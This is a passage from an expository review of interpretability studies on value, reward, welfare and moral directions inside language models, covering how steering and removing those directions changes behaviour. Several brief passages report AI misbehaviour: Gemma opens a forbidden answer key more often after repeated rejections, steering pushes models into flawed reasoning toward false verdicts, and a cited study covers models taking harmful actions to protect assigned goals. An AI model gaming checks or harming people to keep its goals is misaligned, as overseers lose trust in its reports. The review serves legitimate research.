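In Gemma, by contrast, Gilg and colleagues could decide almost every choice between two tasks by steering with their preference vector. But the two experiments differ in many ways. Gemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3-8B, and Gilg and colleagues fitted their vector to choices between tasks and steered both options at once. Their own vector also barely steered choices in a different Qwen model, so failing to steer choices doesn't prove that a direction is unrelated to preference.

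A comparison within Qwen3-8B avoids most of these problems. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the boundary axis, from the same guessing games. It compares the whole paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule with the next paragraph, which the player writes after receiving its first +1 for doing so. After preference training, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word highest more often in both the user's message and the model's reply. Pushing an option up along this axis in the user's message raised how often Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%.

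This makes it harder to attribute the value axis's failure to a fault in the method. The researchers built both directions from text on the player's side of the conversation and applied them to the user's message in the same model, but only the boundary axis made the option more popular. They suggest that this axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval.

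If so, Qwen3-8B has separate directions for expected success and for something like desirability. But the evidence is thin. The effect was only 6.4 percentage points, averaged over ten words. The researchers also used the boundary axis two layers earlier than the value axis, which may have made it easier to influence the choice. And they didn't fit the boundary axis to Qwen's choices, so it may capture only part of what a preference vector would.

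A model may prefer tasks it expects to do well, so researchers who want to separate preference from expected success need easy tasks that the model tends to avoid or hard tasks that it prefers. A crude insult, for example, is easy to write even for a model that avoids writing insults.

Scores on ordinary requests hint that the value axis tracks expected success rather than liking. Jiang and colleagues measured the axis on about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, just before Qwen began its reply. Requests to extract specific information from a passage scored high. Politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, scored lowest, along with requests for a paragraph about living in Austria or a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. A model has no obvious reason to dislike writing about Austria, but that request has no single right answer, so the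 model has less basis for predicting whether its reply will succeed.

Expected success also differs from pleasure. Williams points out that a person can strongly want something, get it and know they have it, yet feel little or no pleasure, as may happen in some kinds of addiction.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the value axis to measure a model's goals or preferences without relying on what the model says about itself. Such an audit could miss a lot, though. In their own results, the trained models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, but that word ranked highest on the axis in only 36% of trials.

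## Directions that separate reward from punishment

### Rewards attached to neutral emoji

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from games that Qwen3-8B only read. The games were in ordinary English, where success and failure already have many associations. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove those associations by training language models in mazes made of emoji that seem neither good nor bad, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt.

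In the maze task Williams describes, each square of a grid holds one of three emoji. The researchers call the emoji that earns a reward Gold, the one that brings a punishment Mold, and the third, which carries a tiny penalty, Path. The model receives its location and the emoji on the neighbouring squares, but never these names, and answers with a compass direction. The main model, the small Qwen3-4B, learned the maze through reinforcement learning.

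After training, the researchers computed a reward vector by averaging the model's activations on runs that ended with a move onto Gold and subtracting the average for all other runs. They computed a punishment vector in the same way from runs that ended on Mold. For comparison, they also computed both vectors in models that had never trained in the maze.

The ruler emoji might still have slightly better associations than the card index emoji, so the researchers also trained models with the two swapped. The effects remained. They also appeared across model sizes, model families and reinforcement-learning algorithms, and largely persisted when the researchers trained the model on examples instead of rewards. The effects therefore don't depend on reward as such, and any training that teaches a model which squares to aim for may be enough to produce them.

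### How opposite the vectors are

Han and colleagues report that the reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions, as they would if both lay on a single scale from bad to good. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. According to Li and colleagues, Han's team reported a cosine of −0.947 at the layer where the vectors were most opposed, but an average of only −0.21 across all layers.

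The way the researchers made the vectors also pushes their cosine below zero. Suppose a model represents the three emoji in unrelated ways, with average activations of (1, 0, 0) for Gold, (0, 1, 0) for Mold and (0, 0, 1) for Path. Subtracting the average of the other two from each gives a reward vector of (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a punishment vector of (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.5, even though the model doesn't represent Gold and Mold as opposites. If the researchers had left Path out, the two vectors would have been exact opposites by definition.

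A cosine of −0.5 is a better baseline than 0. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-4B, the lowest cosine was −0.573 before maze training and −0.948 after it. A second training run, with smaller batches and a different schedule, reached only −0.694.

A reader raised the question about Path with Andy Han, the paper's first author. Han replied that the team had included Path mainly to make the test meaningful, and that the vectors were still opposed when the team subtracted only the Path average from each. This test is much harder to pass. In the example above, it gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of +0.5. The vectors can point in opposite directions only if Path lies between Gold and Mold, as a neutral square should on a scale of reward. Han added that the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line, so one scale doesn't capture all the differences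 between them.

### Effects outside the maze

The vectors also changed models' behaviour on tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment vector gave answers a more negative tone and made models refuse more requests. It also lowered the probability of "True" when a model was asked whether its own answer was correct. On maths problems, the model got stuck in loops of self-doubt, repeatedly writing "Wait" or "Actually, no". Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects.

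Readings along the axis between the two vectors were also higher after a model's correct answers than after its mistakes, on both maths and general-knowledge questions. This held even among answers the model was about equally confident in. But Williams points out that on the maths problems, the researchers told the model whether it was right and took the reading immediately afterwards. Those readings show the model's response to the feedback rather than its own judgment of its work.

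The axis seems to exist before maze training. The vectors steer a model in the same ways before that training, and the effects also appear in models trained only to predict text. But the axis doesn't distinguish moves onto Gold from moves onto Mold until the model is trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training attaches the emoji to an existing scale. They call this scale the functional welfare axis and describe it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, without claiming that the system feels anything.

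Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between the axis and the good-to-bad dimension of emotion vectors like those Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, so most of the axis represents something else. Still, the reward vector falls on the side of pleasant emotions and the punishment vector on the side of unpleasant ones, a split that the vectors from untrained models don't show.

### What steering along the axis changes

 

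According to the LessWrong post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, the axis combines a record of whether the model is succeeding with its reactions to success or failure. Pushing a model towards reward may therefore make it falsely believe it has succeeded. Similarly, a student who wrongly believes an exam is going well will sound more cheerful and check fewer answers, without wanting anything different.

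Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* why some critics doubt that such measurements can reveal anything about welfare. They argue that the same development process produces a model and the signs of its welfare, so developers can create or suppress those signs, and nothing outside the measurements shows whether the measurements are right. Steering a model until it sounds distressed could be an example of creating such signs. Han's team partly answers this criticism by requiring an axis to respond to success as well as to change behaviour when steered.

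Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a functional state is worth talking about only if it helps explain what a model does. They therefore looked for such a state without steering the model. They reconstructed the welfare axis in Gemma 3 27B and repeatedly told the model that its answers were wrong. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised the frustration in its replies by 4.25 points on a ten-point scale, as judged by another model. Readings on the axis also moved towards distress, as did the model's reports of its own feelings. But the axis moved most on ordinary requests, while self-reported distress was greatest when a hostile user kept changing what counted as a good answer. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the model has a family of related states instead of a single one, which counts against a concentrated signal.

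Han's team compares the axis to the brain's common currency, but Williams argues that the evidence isn't enough to support the comparison. A common currency for choices would need a separate score for each option and a way to compare the scores. The researchers found only one reading at a time, for the move the model was already making. The axis might still influence whether a model continues with an approach or abandons it, which would explain the backtracking, but the team tested backtracking only on maths problems. In the maze, each square turns into Mold after a visit, so the model can't usefully retrace its steps.

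Williams also finds no evidence that the axis is a common currency for learning, which would record how good an outcome was so that the model could choose better next time. During training, the reward comes from outside the model and changes its weights directly, so the model doesn't have to represent it. The training also doesn't seem to have created a general preference for the rewarded emoji. When the reader asked whether a trained model sees itself as seeking Gold, Han answered that it probably doesn't like the emoji outside the maze, but that the team hadn't studied this rigorously.

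### A wind that the agent cannot avoid

If a direction measures how good an outcome is, then gaining 15 points should produce the same reading however the model learns of it. Li and colleagues designed a maze to test this. The agent makes fifteen moves, and partway through, an unavoidable wind carries it to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the agent receives a message three steps ahead identifying which kind of square it will be, so the model learns of the same outcome earlier.

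After the wind, the model receives a report of the change in its score as a number or a sentence, such as "The wind event added fifteen points to your score." Li and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations after bad winds from the average after good ones. They did this in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, and in a copy of Qwen3-4B that they had trained with Han's maze setup. Their direction serves a similar purpose to the functional welfare axis, but they built it from different events.

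Directions fitted to numeric reports worked almost as well on verbal ones. In Qwen3-4B, such a direction separated good outcomes from bad ones with an AUC of 0.670 on numeric reports and 0.648 on verbal reports, where guessing scores 0.5. It kept 87% of its advantage over chance, and every other model kept at least that much. Directions fitted to verbal reports transferred less well to numeric ones, keeping between 37% and 88% of their advantage, depending on the model.

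The warning made a larger difference. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to runs with a warning scored 0.830 on other runs with a warning but 0.580 on runs without one, although the score report was the same in both. It kept 24% of its advantage over chance, while the directions in the other three original models kept between 30% and 55%. All the models could correctly say whether their score had gone up or down, so they had not misunderstood the reports.

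These percentages somewhat overstate the failure of invariance, because outcomes without a warning are usually harder to read. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction fitted to runs without a warning scores only 0.670 on them, which is 0.170 above chance. The direction fitted to runs with a warning scores 0.080 above chance on the same runs, so it recovers about half of the available signal. It also recovers about half in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss, and all of it in Gemma.

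Li and colleagues also edited transcripts after the runs. In one pair, the good outcome originally read 16.5 points higher than the bad one. It read 5.1 points lower when they swapped only the two warnings, but still 14.9 points higher when they swapped the sentences giving the coordinates where the wind had dropped the agent. On average, swapping the warnings eliminated the gap. But these transcripts contained no score reports, so the warning was the only sentence that identified which kind of square the wind would reach. Swapping it therefore changed both what the model could know about the outcome and how it had found out.

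The functional welfare axis may depend less on history than Li and colleagues' direction does. They applied Han's procedure to the maze-trained model and read the direction at the end of the prompt. When carried over between runs with and without a warning, it kept 75% of its advantage over chance, compared with 22% before training. Their own direction kept only 40% after training. However, when they read Han's version at the model's move, it did not carry over at all.

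### Should a value signal depend on expectation?

A defender of the direction could reply that real value signals depend on expectation, as the response of dopamine neurons to juice does. Li and colleagues accept that a state could include expectation or how the model interprets events. Their results rule out only the idea that the direction measures the outcome alone.

But the readings mostly don't change the way dopamine signals do. Good and bad winds are equally likely, so before any warning the agent should expect 0 points from the wind. If a warning then signals a gain of 15 points, the temporal-difference error is about +15 at the warning and about 0 when the points arrive. Without a warning, the error is +15 when the wind strikes. So a signal for this error should separate good winds from bad ones better when they come without warning.

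In three of the four original models, outcomes were instead easier to separate after a warning than without one (in Qwen3-4B, an AUC of 0.830 against 0.670). Only GPT-oss showed the reverse (0.886 against 0.942). A simpler explanation is that with a warning, the text mentions the outcome twice instead of once. These results aren't decisive, because AUC measures how reliably a signal separates outcomes, not how strong the signal is. The researchers also took their readings at the agent's next move, when a brief response to surprise might have passed.

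The direction behaves more like a value function before the wind arrives. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%, then 15 points are worth about 12.9 three steps away and 14.3 one step away, so the gap between good and bad readings should grow as the wind approaches. It grew in both Qwen models and GPT-oss, shrank in Gemma, and hardly changed in the maze-trained model.

After the wind, however, a value function should no longer count the 15 points, because it counts only what is still to come. Li and colleagues fitted their direction to those later moments, so it must partly reflect what has already happened. This helps explain why, before maze training, the direction added so little to predictions of future reward.

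A signal that depends on history can still represent value, but anyone who proposes one needs to say in advance how expectation should change it. A developer who used this direction as a monitor would also need to know what the model had been told, much as someone interpreting a monkey's value cells needs to know the recent range of offers.

### Why steering and removal disagree

Li and colleagues also used the warnings to test whether the agent's moves depend on their direction. They measured how far a bad warning moves Qwen3-4B's activations along the direction, then added the same amount in runs without a warning. This changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, while shifts of the same size along random directions changed at most 1%. At six times the strength, their direction changed about half of the moves, and random directions changed 3–4%.

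Removing the direction had almost no effect on how often the agent made different moves after good and bad warnings. The rate was 31.3% with the direction intact and 30.3% with it removed. The removal did alter the model, since it changed 8.2% of individual moves.

These results are compatible. A bad warning changes about 41% of moves, more than ten times as many as the matching push along the direction, so most of its effect must come through something else. For example, if a warning shifts the score that decides the next move by 11 points, 1 through this direction and 10 through others, removing the direction still leaves a shift of 10 points. Pushing along it six times as hard as usual adds 6 points, which is enough to change many moves. Pushing along the direction can therefore control behaviour that hardly depends on it. Similarly, electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex biased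 monkeys' choices, although rats could still make familiar choices with that region silenced.

The warning itself, which is still in the model's input, is one likely source of the other 10 points. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the point where the model chose a move, so later layers could still retrieve the information from earlier words. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that activations stored at earlier words can carry such a signal. Berg and Kaiser had models read passages about two invented zones and added a positive or negative valence vector while the models read about one of them. They then stopped steering and asked the models to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, but in five of seven models, more positive steering made the steered zone more attractive. Because Berg and Kaiser added the signal themselves,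 their experiment doesn't show that models normally store valence this way.

Removing a direction from every layer can have a much larger effect than removing it from one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a direction that makes a model's answers derail, and deleted it at all 80 layers so that later layers couldn't restore it. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second set. The main test on Qwen3-4B removed the direction from only one layer, so it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't need that direction.

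A direction can also predict behaviour without controlling it. When Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma's answers seven times, its rate of rule-breaking rose from 49% to 65%, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key. Probes for frustration and desperation predicted when it would break a rule. But steering the model towards desperation slightly reduced rule-breaking, about as much as steering it in a random direction did, though the steering was weak.

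The wind is also limited as a test of whether choices depend on value, because the agent can't avoid it or reach either scoring square beforehand, and so has no useful way to act on a warning. The moves that change after a warning are not choices between better and worse outcomes. A closer parallel to the monkeys' juice task would let the agent give up some points to escape a bad wind, and then check whether removing the direction changed how many points it gave up.

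Reward training made the model depend more on the direction. Li and colleagues removed it at three layers and measured how much the probabilities of the four possible moves differed between good and bad warnings. Removal shrank this difference by 2% in the original Qwen3-4B, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 19% in the maze-trained copy. Part of the contrast arises because training had already halved the warnings' effect, but the absolute reduction was also about five times as large in the trained copy (0.022 against 0.004). The comparison rests on one training run, and most of the warnings' effect remained after removal even in the trained copy.

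## Whether different kinds of judgment share one direction

### An axis for what is good and what is true

A direction that tracks points in a maze represents only one kind of value. If language models have a common currency, the same direction should also be used in judgments about policies, headlines and words. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) contrasts two possible designs. A model could have a specialised module for each kind of judgment, or it could place all judgments on one scale, as the common-currency hypothesis proposes for the brain.

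They showed Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and had it either answer A for support and B for opposition or rate its support from 0 to 9. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most without using labels, to the activations just before the answer. At layer 28 of 48, the top direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision. No other direction had a correlation above 0.3 with the decision.

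We would expect activations recorded just before an answer to vary with the answer, especially since Lu and colleagues chose statements that the model supported about as often as it opposed. Their tests on other tasks are more informative. Adding the direction to the activations made the model judge news headlines as more positive. It also made the model choose the favourable word from pairs such as "healthy" and "unhealthy", with an effect of 0.80 per unit of steering. On neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple", the effect was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

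In another test, the model judged whether statements of plain fact, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong, and the researchers again extracted the main direction of variation. The statements' scores along this direction and the original one correlated at 0.995. For simple sums, the correlation was 0.988. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents what is good and what is true on a shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

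The two directions are less similar than the 0.995 correlation between their scores implies. Suppose true statements have activations of (10, 0) and false ones (0, 0). The direction (1, 0) gives them scores of 10 and 0, while the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives them 6 and 0. These scores correlate perfectly, although the cosine between the directions is only 0.6. Lu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by correlating the weights that make up the directions. The original direction correlated at 0.640 with the one for true and false statements, and at 0.556 with one for pleasant and unpleasant words. Unrelated directions would correlate at about 0, so the overlap is large, but much of each direction is not shared.

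Steering along the axis also changed the model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues asked whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet and had the model explain its thinking before it answered. When they pushed it towards "right", it could claim that "i" comes before "h" and so reach the wrong answer. When asked whether toads are frogs, the model stressed the differences between them when pushed towards "no" and their taxonomic relationship when pushed towards "yes". Lu and colleagues describe this as reasoning to support a verdict. It could also happen without a verdict in advance, because an explanation contains many small judgments and steering may shift each one.

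Similar effects appeared in eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering shifted each model's judgments of both statements and headlines, and made each model more likely to reach false answers through consistent arguments.

### Value or agreement

The axis might represent agreement rather than how good something is, since supporting a policy and calling a statement right are both ways of saying yes. The alphabet test makes this explanation more plausible, because the claim that "b" comes before "a" is false but not bad. The preference vector in Gemma also separated true statements from false ones, so the same doubt applies to it.

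In some of Lu and colleagues' controls, the model answered with A or B for statements, M or N for headlines, digits for ratings, and "right" or "wrong" for letters, so the axis can't simply favour one answer word. But the favourable end of the scale always went with an affirmative answer (support, positive or right), so changing the answer letters doesn't separate favourable judgment from affirmation.

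The word pairs are better evidence for value, because choosing "happy" over "sad" doesn't mean agreeing with anyone. However, the 80 pairs also include "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose". Lu and colleagues report a single effect for all the pairs, so it's unclear how much of it comes from words about agreement.

In the smallest model, the axis predicted the model's own answers about letters almost perfectly (AUC 0.999) but was much worse at predicting the truth (0.719). That suggests the axis tracks what the model is about to endorse. In the largest model, the axis predicted the truth (0.999) better than the model's own answers (0.938), so it can't be just a copy of the answer the model is about to give.

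Agreement also appears to involve more than one signal. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in a model's early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but that the cosine falls below 0.2 by the middle layers. The direction for flattering the user stays nearly at right angles to both throughout. If everything favourable lay on one axis, praise and agreement should overlap more.

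Researchers could separate value from agreement by asking whether a policy deserves support, and then whether it deserves opposition. For a policy the model rates favorably, a value signal should be equally high both times, while an agreement signal should be high for the first question and low for the second. Suppose good policies score 8 points above bad ones when "yes" means support, but only 2 points above when "yes" means opposition. If the effects of value and agreement add up, value contributes 5 points and agreement 3, since 5 + 3 = 8 and 5 − 3 = 2.

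Jiang and colleagues used a reversal like this on their value axis, but Lu and colleagues did not. Averaging over both wordings would also cancel any general tendency to favor one answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models questioned in English lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

### Good deeds and expensive watches

Another approach defines directions from descriptions alone, so the directions can't reflect agreement with a question. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, subtracted average activations on descriptions of harmful acts from those on descriptions of virtuous acts to get a moral direction. They built similar directions for grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences and for expensive versus cheap objects.

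They then wrote sentences in which these qualities varied independently. One set described 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each with four levels of grammatical error. Another paired each act with an object at four price levels, such as a $25 watch or a $7,500 one. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

Many models confused moral, grammatical and economic judgments. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and an equally flawless one about funding clean water 9.29. Its estimates of an object's worth correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the associated act, but only at 0.30 with the object's price. Grammar and price, however, hardly affected moral ratings. The confusion also varied between models. Gemma 3 27B confused grammar with morality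 but estimated prices fairly well, while GPT-5.4 nano did the opposite.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the moral direction caused these errors by removing it and by reversing it, which turns a positive score into an equal negative one. Removing it had no reliable effect. Reversing it in Qwen2.5-7B raised the correlation between estimated and true prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings also improved. The control ratings, of animal size and US state temperature, did not change.

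These results are hard to explain as an effect of saying yes, so they are better evidence than the alphabet test that different kinds of judgment partly share a representation of "good". But the overlap looks more like one judgment interfering with another than a common scale for comparing them. Someone using a common scale can weigh a watch's price against the wrongness of stealing it and still know what the watch costs. The overlap also changes sign between layers, which a fixed scale from bad to good would not do. In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences about moral acts scored higher on the price direction in early layers but much lower at layer 17 (correlation −0.80).

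### Separate probes with a shared part

Other researchers have read and steered human values one at a time. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models. GPT-4o scored each word of the training text from 0 to 6 for its relevance to a value, and each probe learned to predict those scores from activations.

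Each probe responded more strongly to text about its own value than to text about the others. This held for abstract descriptions like the ones in training, stories that illustrated the value, and explanations of a decision. Steering along a probe's direction changed whether models judged a story relevant to the value and which of two actions they chose, but not their judgments about the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors. They also note that the models had already judged almost all of these descriptions clearly relevant or irrelevant, which left few borderline judgments for steering to change. For the stories and decisions, they had excluded the clear-cut cases.

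These probes measure how much a text concerns a value, so an essay attacking patriotism may score as high as one praising it. Distinct probes therefore don't show that a model lacks a common scale for the worth of options.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers a model with 31 values, from tradition and security to karma and truthfulness. For each request, the system selects the six most relevant values, writes a separate response while steering towards each, and has another model combine the results. It keeps the values apart because steering towards several at once makes the output unstable and dilutes each value. This is a practical reason to use separate directions, but dilution would also be expected if the values shared a common scale, because a push towards tradition could cancel out an equal push towards independence.

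Separate directions can also share a component. Suppose there are two activations, one that represents goodness in general and another that is positive for honesty and negative for kindness. The direction for honesty might be (0.8, 0.6) and the one for kindness (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so they look fairly distinct. An honest act with activations (8, 6) scores 10 for honesty and 2.8 for kindness, while a kind act with activations (8, −6) scores the reverse. Each probe picks out its own value, as in *BACH-V*.

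Yet the honesty and kindness directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the shared direction, (1, 0), so adding 5 times that direction raises both scores by 4. Whether a researcher finds one value or two therefore depends on whether they look for the main thing the probes have in common or study each probe separately.

Real directions for moral concepts show a similar pattern. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in a model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. If each direction consisted of one shared part and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.26 would mean the shared part made up about 26% of its squared length.

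This number depends on which neutral sentences the probes are trained on. Each probe separated moral sentences from neutral sentences written to match them. When Reblitz-Richardson instead trained probes for six non-moral concepts against a single pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine between them rose to 0.53, because every probe learned to recognize the same neutral text. Matched sentences avoid this problem. But moral statements are also emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether charged sentences with no moral content share the same component. The shared component could also represent only that a sentence raises a moral issue, rather than goodness.

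### When values conflict within one choice

A common component across judgments would be useful for choice only if the model used it to weigh one consideration against another. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Che and Wu wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, one user wants instructions for knocking down a wasp nest tonight, which pits helpfulness against avoiding harm. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value, and the difference between the scores showed which value the response preserved better.

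Che and Wu fitted a direction to each kind of conflict, found the axis these directions had most in common, and gave every value a position on it. These positions can be used to make predictions about conflicts nobody has labelled. For example, if privacy sits 3 points above helpfulness and honesty sits 1 point above helpfulness, privacy should sit 2 points above honesty.

Che and Wu tested this by leaving out one pair of values at a time and predicting which value would win from the positions learned on other pairs. The average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.81 in the five models they studied. These readings averaged activations over the whole response, so the model had already written the answer that revealed the winner. Readings from the prompt alone reached 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the words, but the prompt readings relied on labelled examples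 of the conflict being predicted.

Steering also worked on unlabelled pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering up instead of down along a predicted direction moved the difference between the two values' scores by an average of 42.8 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2.

The shared axis may mostly contrast doing what the user asks with holding back, which is narrower than a scale of worth. It worked best when one of the conflicting values was helpfulness or autonomy, and worse when both were protective, such as fairness and privacy. Removing a direction for refusal left most of the predictive signal in place, so the axis doesn't only represent outright refusal, but it could still represent caution.

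Some of its predictions were also wrong. When Che and Wu placed the values using only ten kinds of conflict, they got the order of honesty and privacy wrong in 88% of resampled tests on Qwen2.5-14B. Only one of those ten conflicts involved privacy, so the position of privacy may just have been poorly measured. Che and Wu say further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism the model itself uses.

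Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied a choice more like a monkey's choice between juices. Gemma-2-9B had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and would earn that many points, but the prompt attached pain to option 3 or pleasure to option 2. The model almost never chose 3 when it came with pain. This makes it hard to estimate how many points the model would give up to avoid a given amount of pain, just as it would be hard to estimate an exchange rate between two juices if the monkey always refused one of them.

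A direction separating pain from pleasure perfectly distinguished the two kinds of prompt, though word count alone gave an AUC of 0.741. Steering along the direction had a modest effect. Before steering, the model's output score for "2" was 1.25 higher than its score for "3". At layer 15, the strongest steering towards pleasure increased this difference by 0.94, and the strongest steering towards pain reduced it by 1.56. Removing the direction at the same layer reduced it by only 0.125. At layer 13, steering had the opposite effects.

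Bianco and Shiller averaged over prompts in which option 2 brings pleasure and prompts in which option 3 brings pain, which may hide part of the effect. If the direction represents how pleasant the outcome attached to an option is, a push towards pleasure should favour option 2 in the first kind of prompt and option 3 in the second, so the two effects could partly cancel. Bianco and Shiller also examined only the first 16 of 42 layers. Their results show that information about pain and pleasure can influence the choice, but they did not look for a later signal that combines this information with points.

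### Looking for a total

Behavioural studies describe such totals without looking for them inside the model. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models predict what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's terrible cake, and explained the models' choices with a weighted sum of how informative a remark is, how kind it is, and how it makes the speaker look.

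Considering only information and kindness, suppose "bad" scores 10 for information and 0 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores 6 and 5. With weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness, "bad" scores higher overall, 7 to 5.7. With equal weights, "not amazing" scores higher, 5.5 to 5. Murthy and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave more weight to information relative to kindness. But as with the choice between snacks, fitting weights to a model's choices doesn't show that the model computes a total.

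Researchers cannot rely on a model's own account of how it decided. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that the attribute models named as decisive only partly matched the one their choices implied. Some mismatches came from close trade-offs, but others remained when one attribute clearly mattered most. Priorities inferred from choices can also vary with the method. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them.

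None of these studies located separate signals for an option's attributes and then tested whether a later signal held their total. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) is a good starting point for such a test. It trained models to choose between options that differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, using attribute weights the researchers had set. The researchers confirmed from the models' choices that the training had worked, so they knew roughly what total each option should have.

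Suppose floor area has a weight of 3 and ceiling height a weight of 1. A condo that scores 2 for area and 4 for height is worth 10, and so is one that scores 3 and 1. A signal for total worth should be the same for both condos, even though the signals for area and height differ. If training then swapped the weights, the condos would be worth 14 and 6, and the signal should change to match.

A linear probe could still pass this test by adding up the attributes itself. Researchers could prevent that by making value depend on combinations of attributes, as in the experiments with invented objects where people with vmPFC damage struggled. If high ceilings add value to a large condo but reduce the value of a small one, no weighted sum of separate signals for area and height can give the right values. If a linear probe succeeded, that would show the model had already combined the two attributes,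 and steering could then test whether the combined signal affects its choice.
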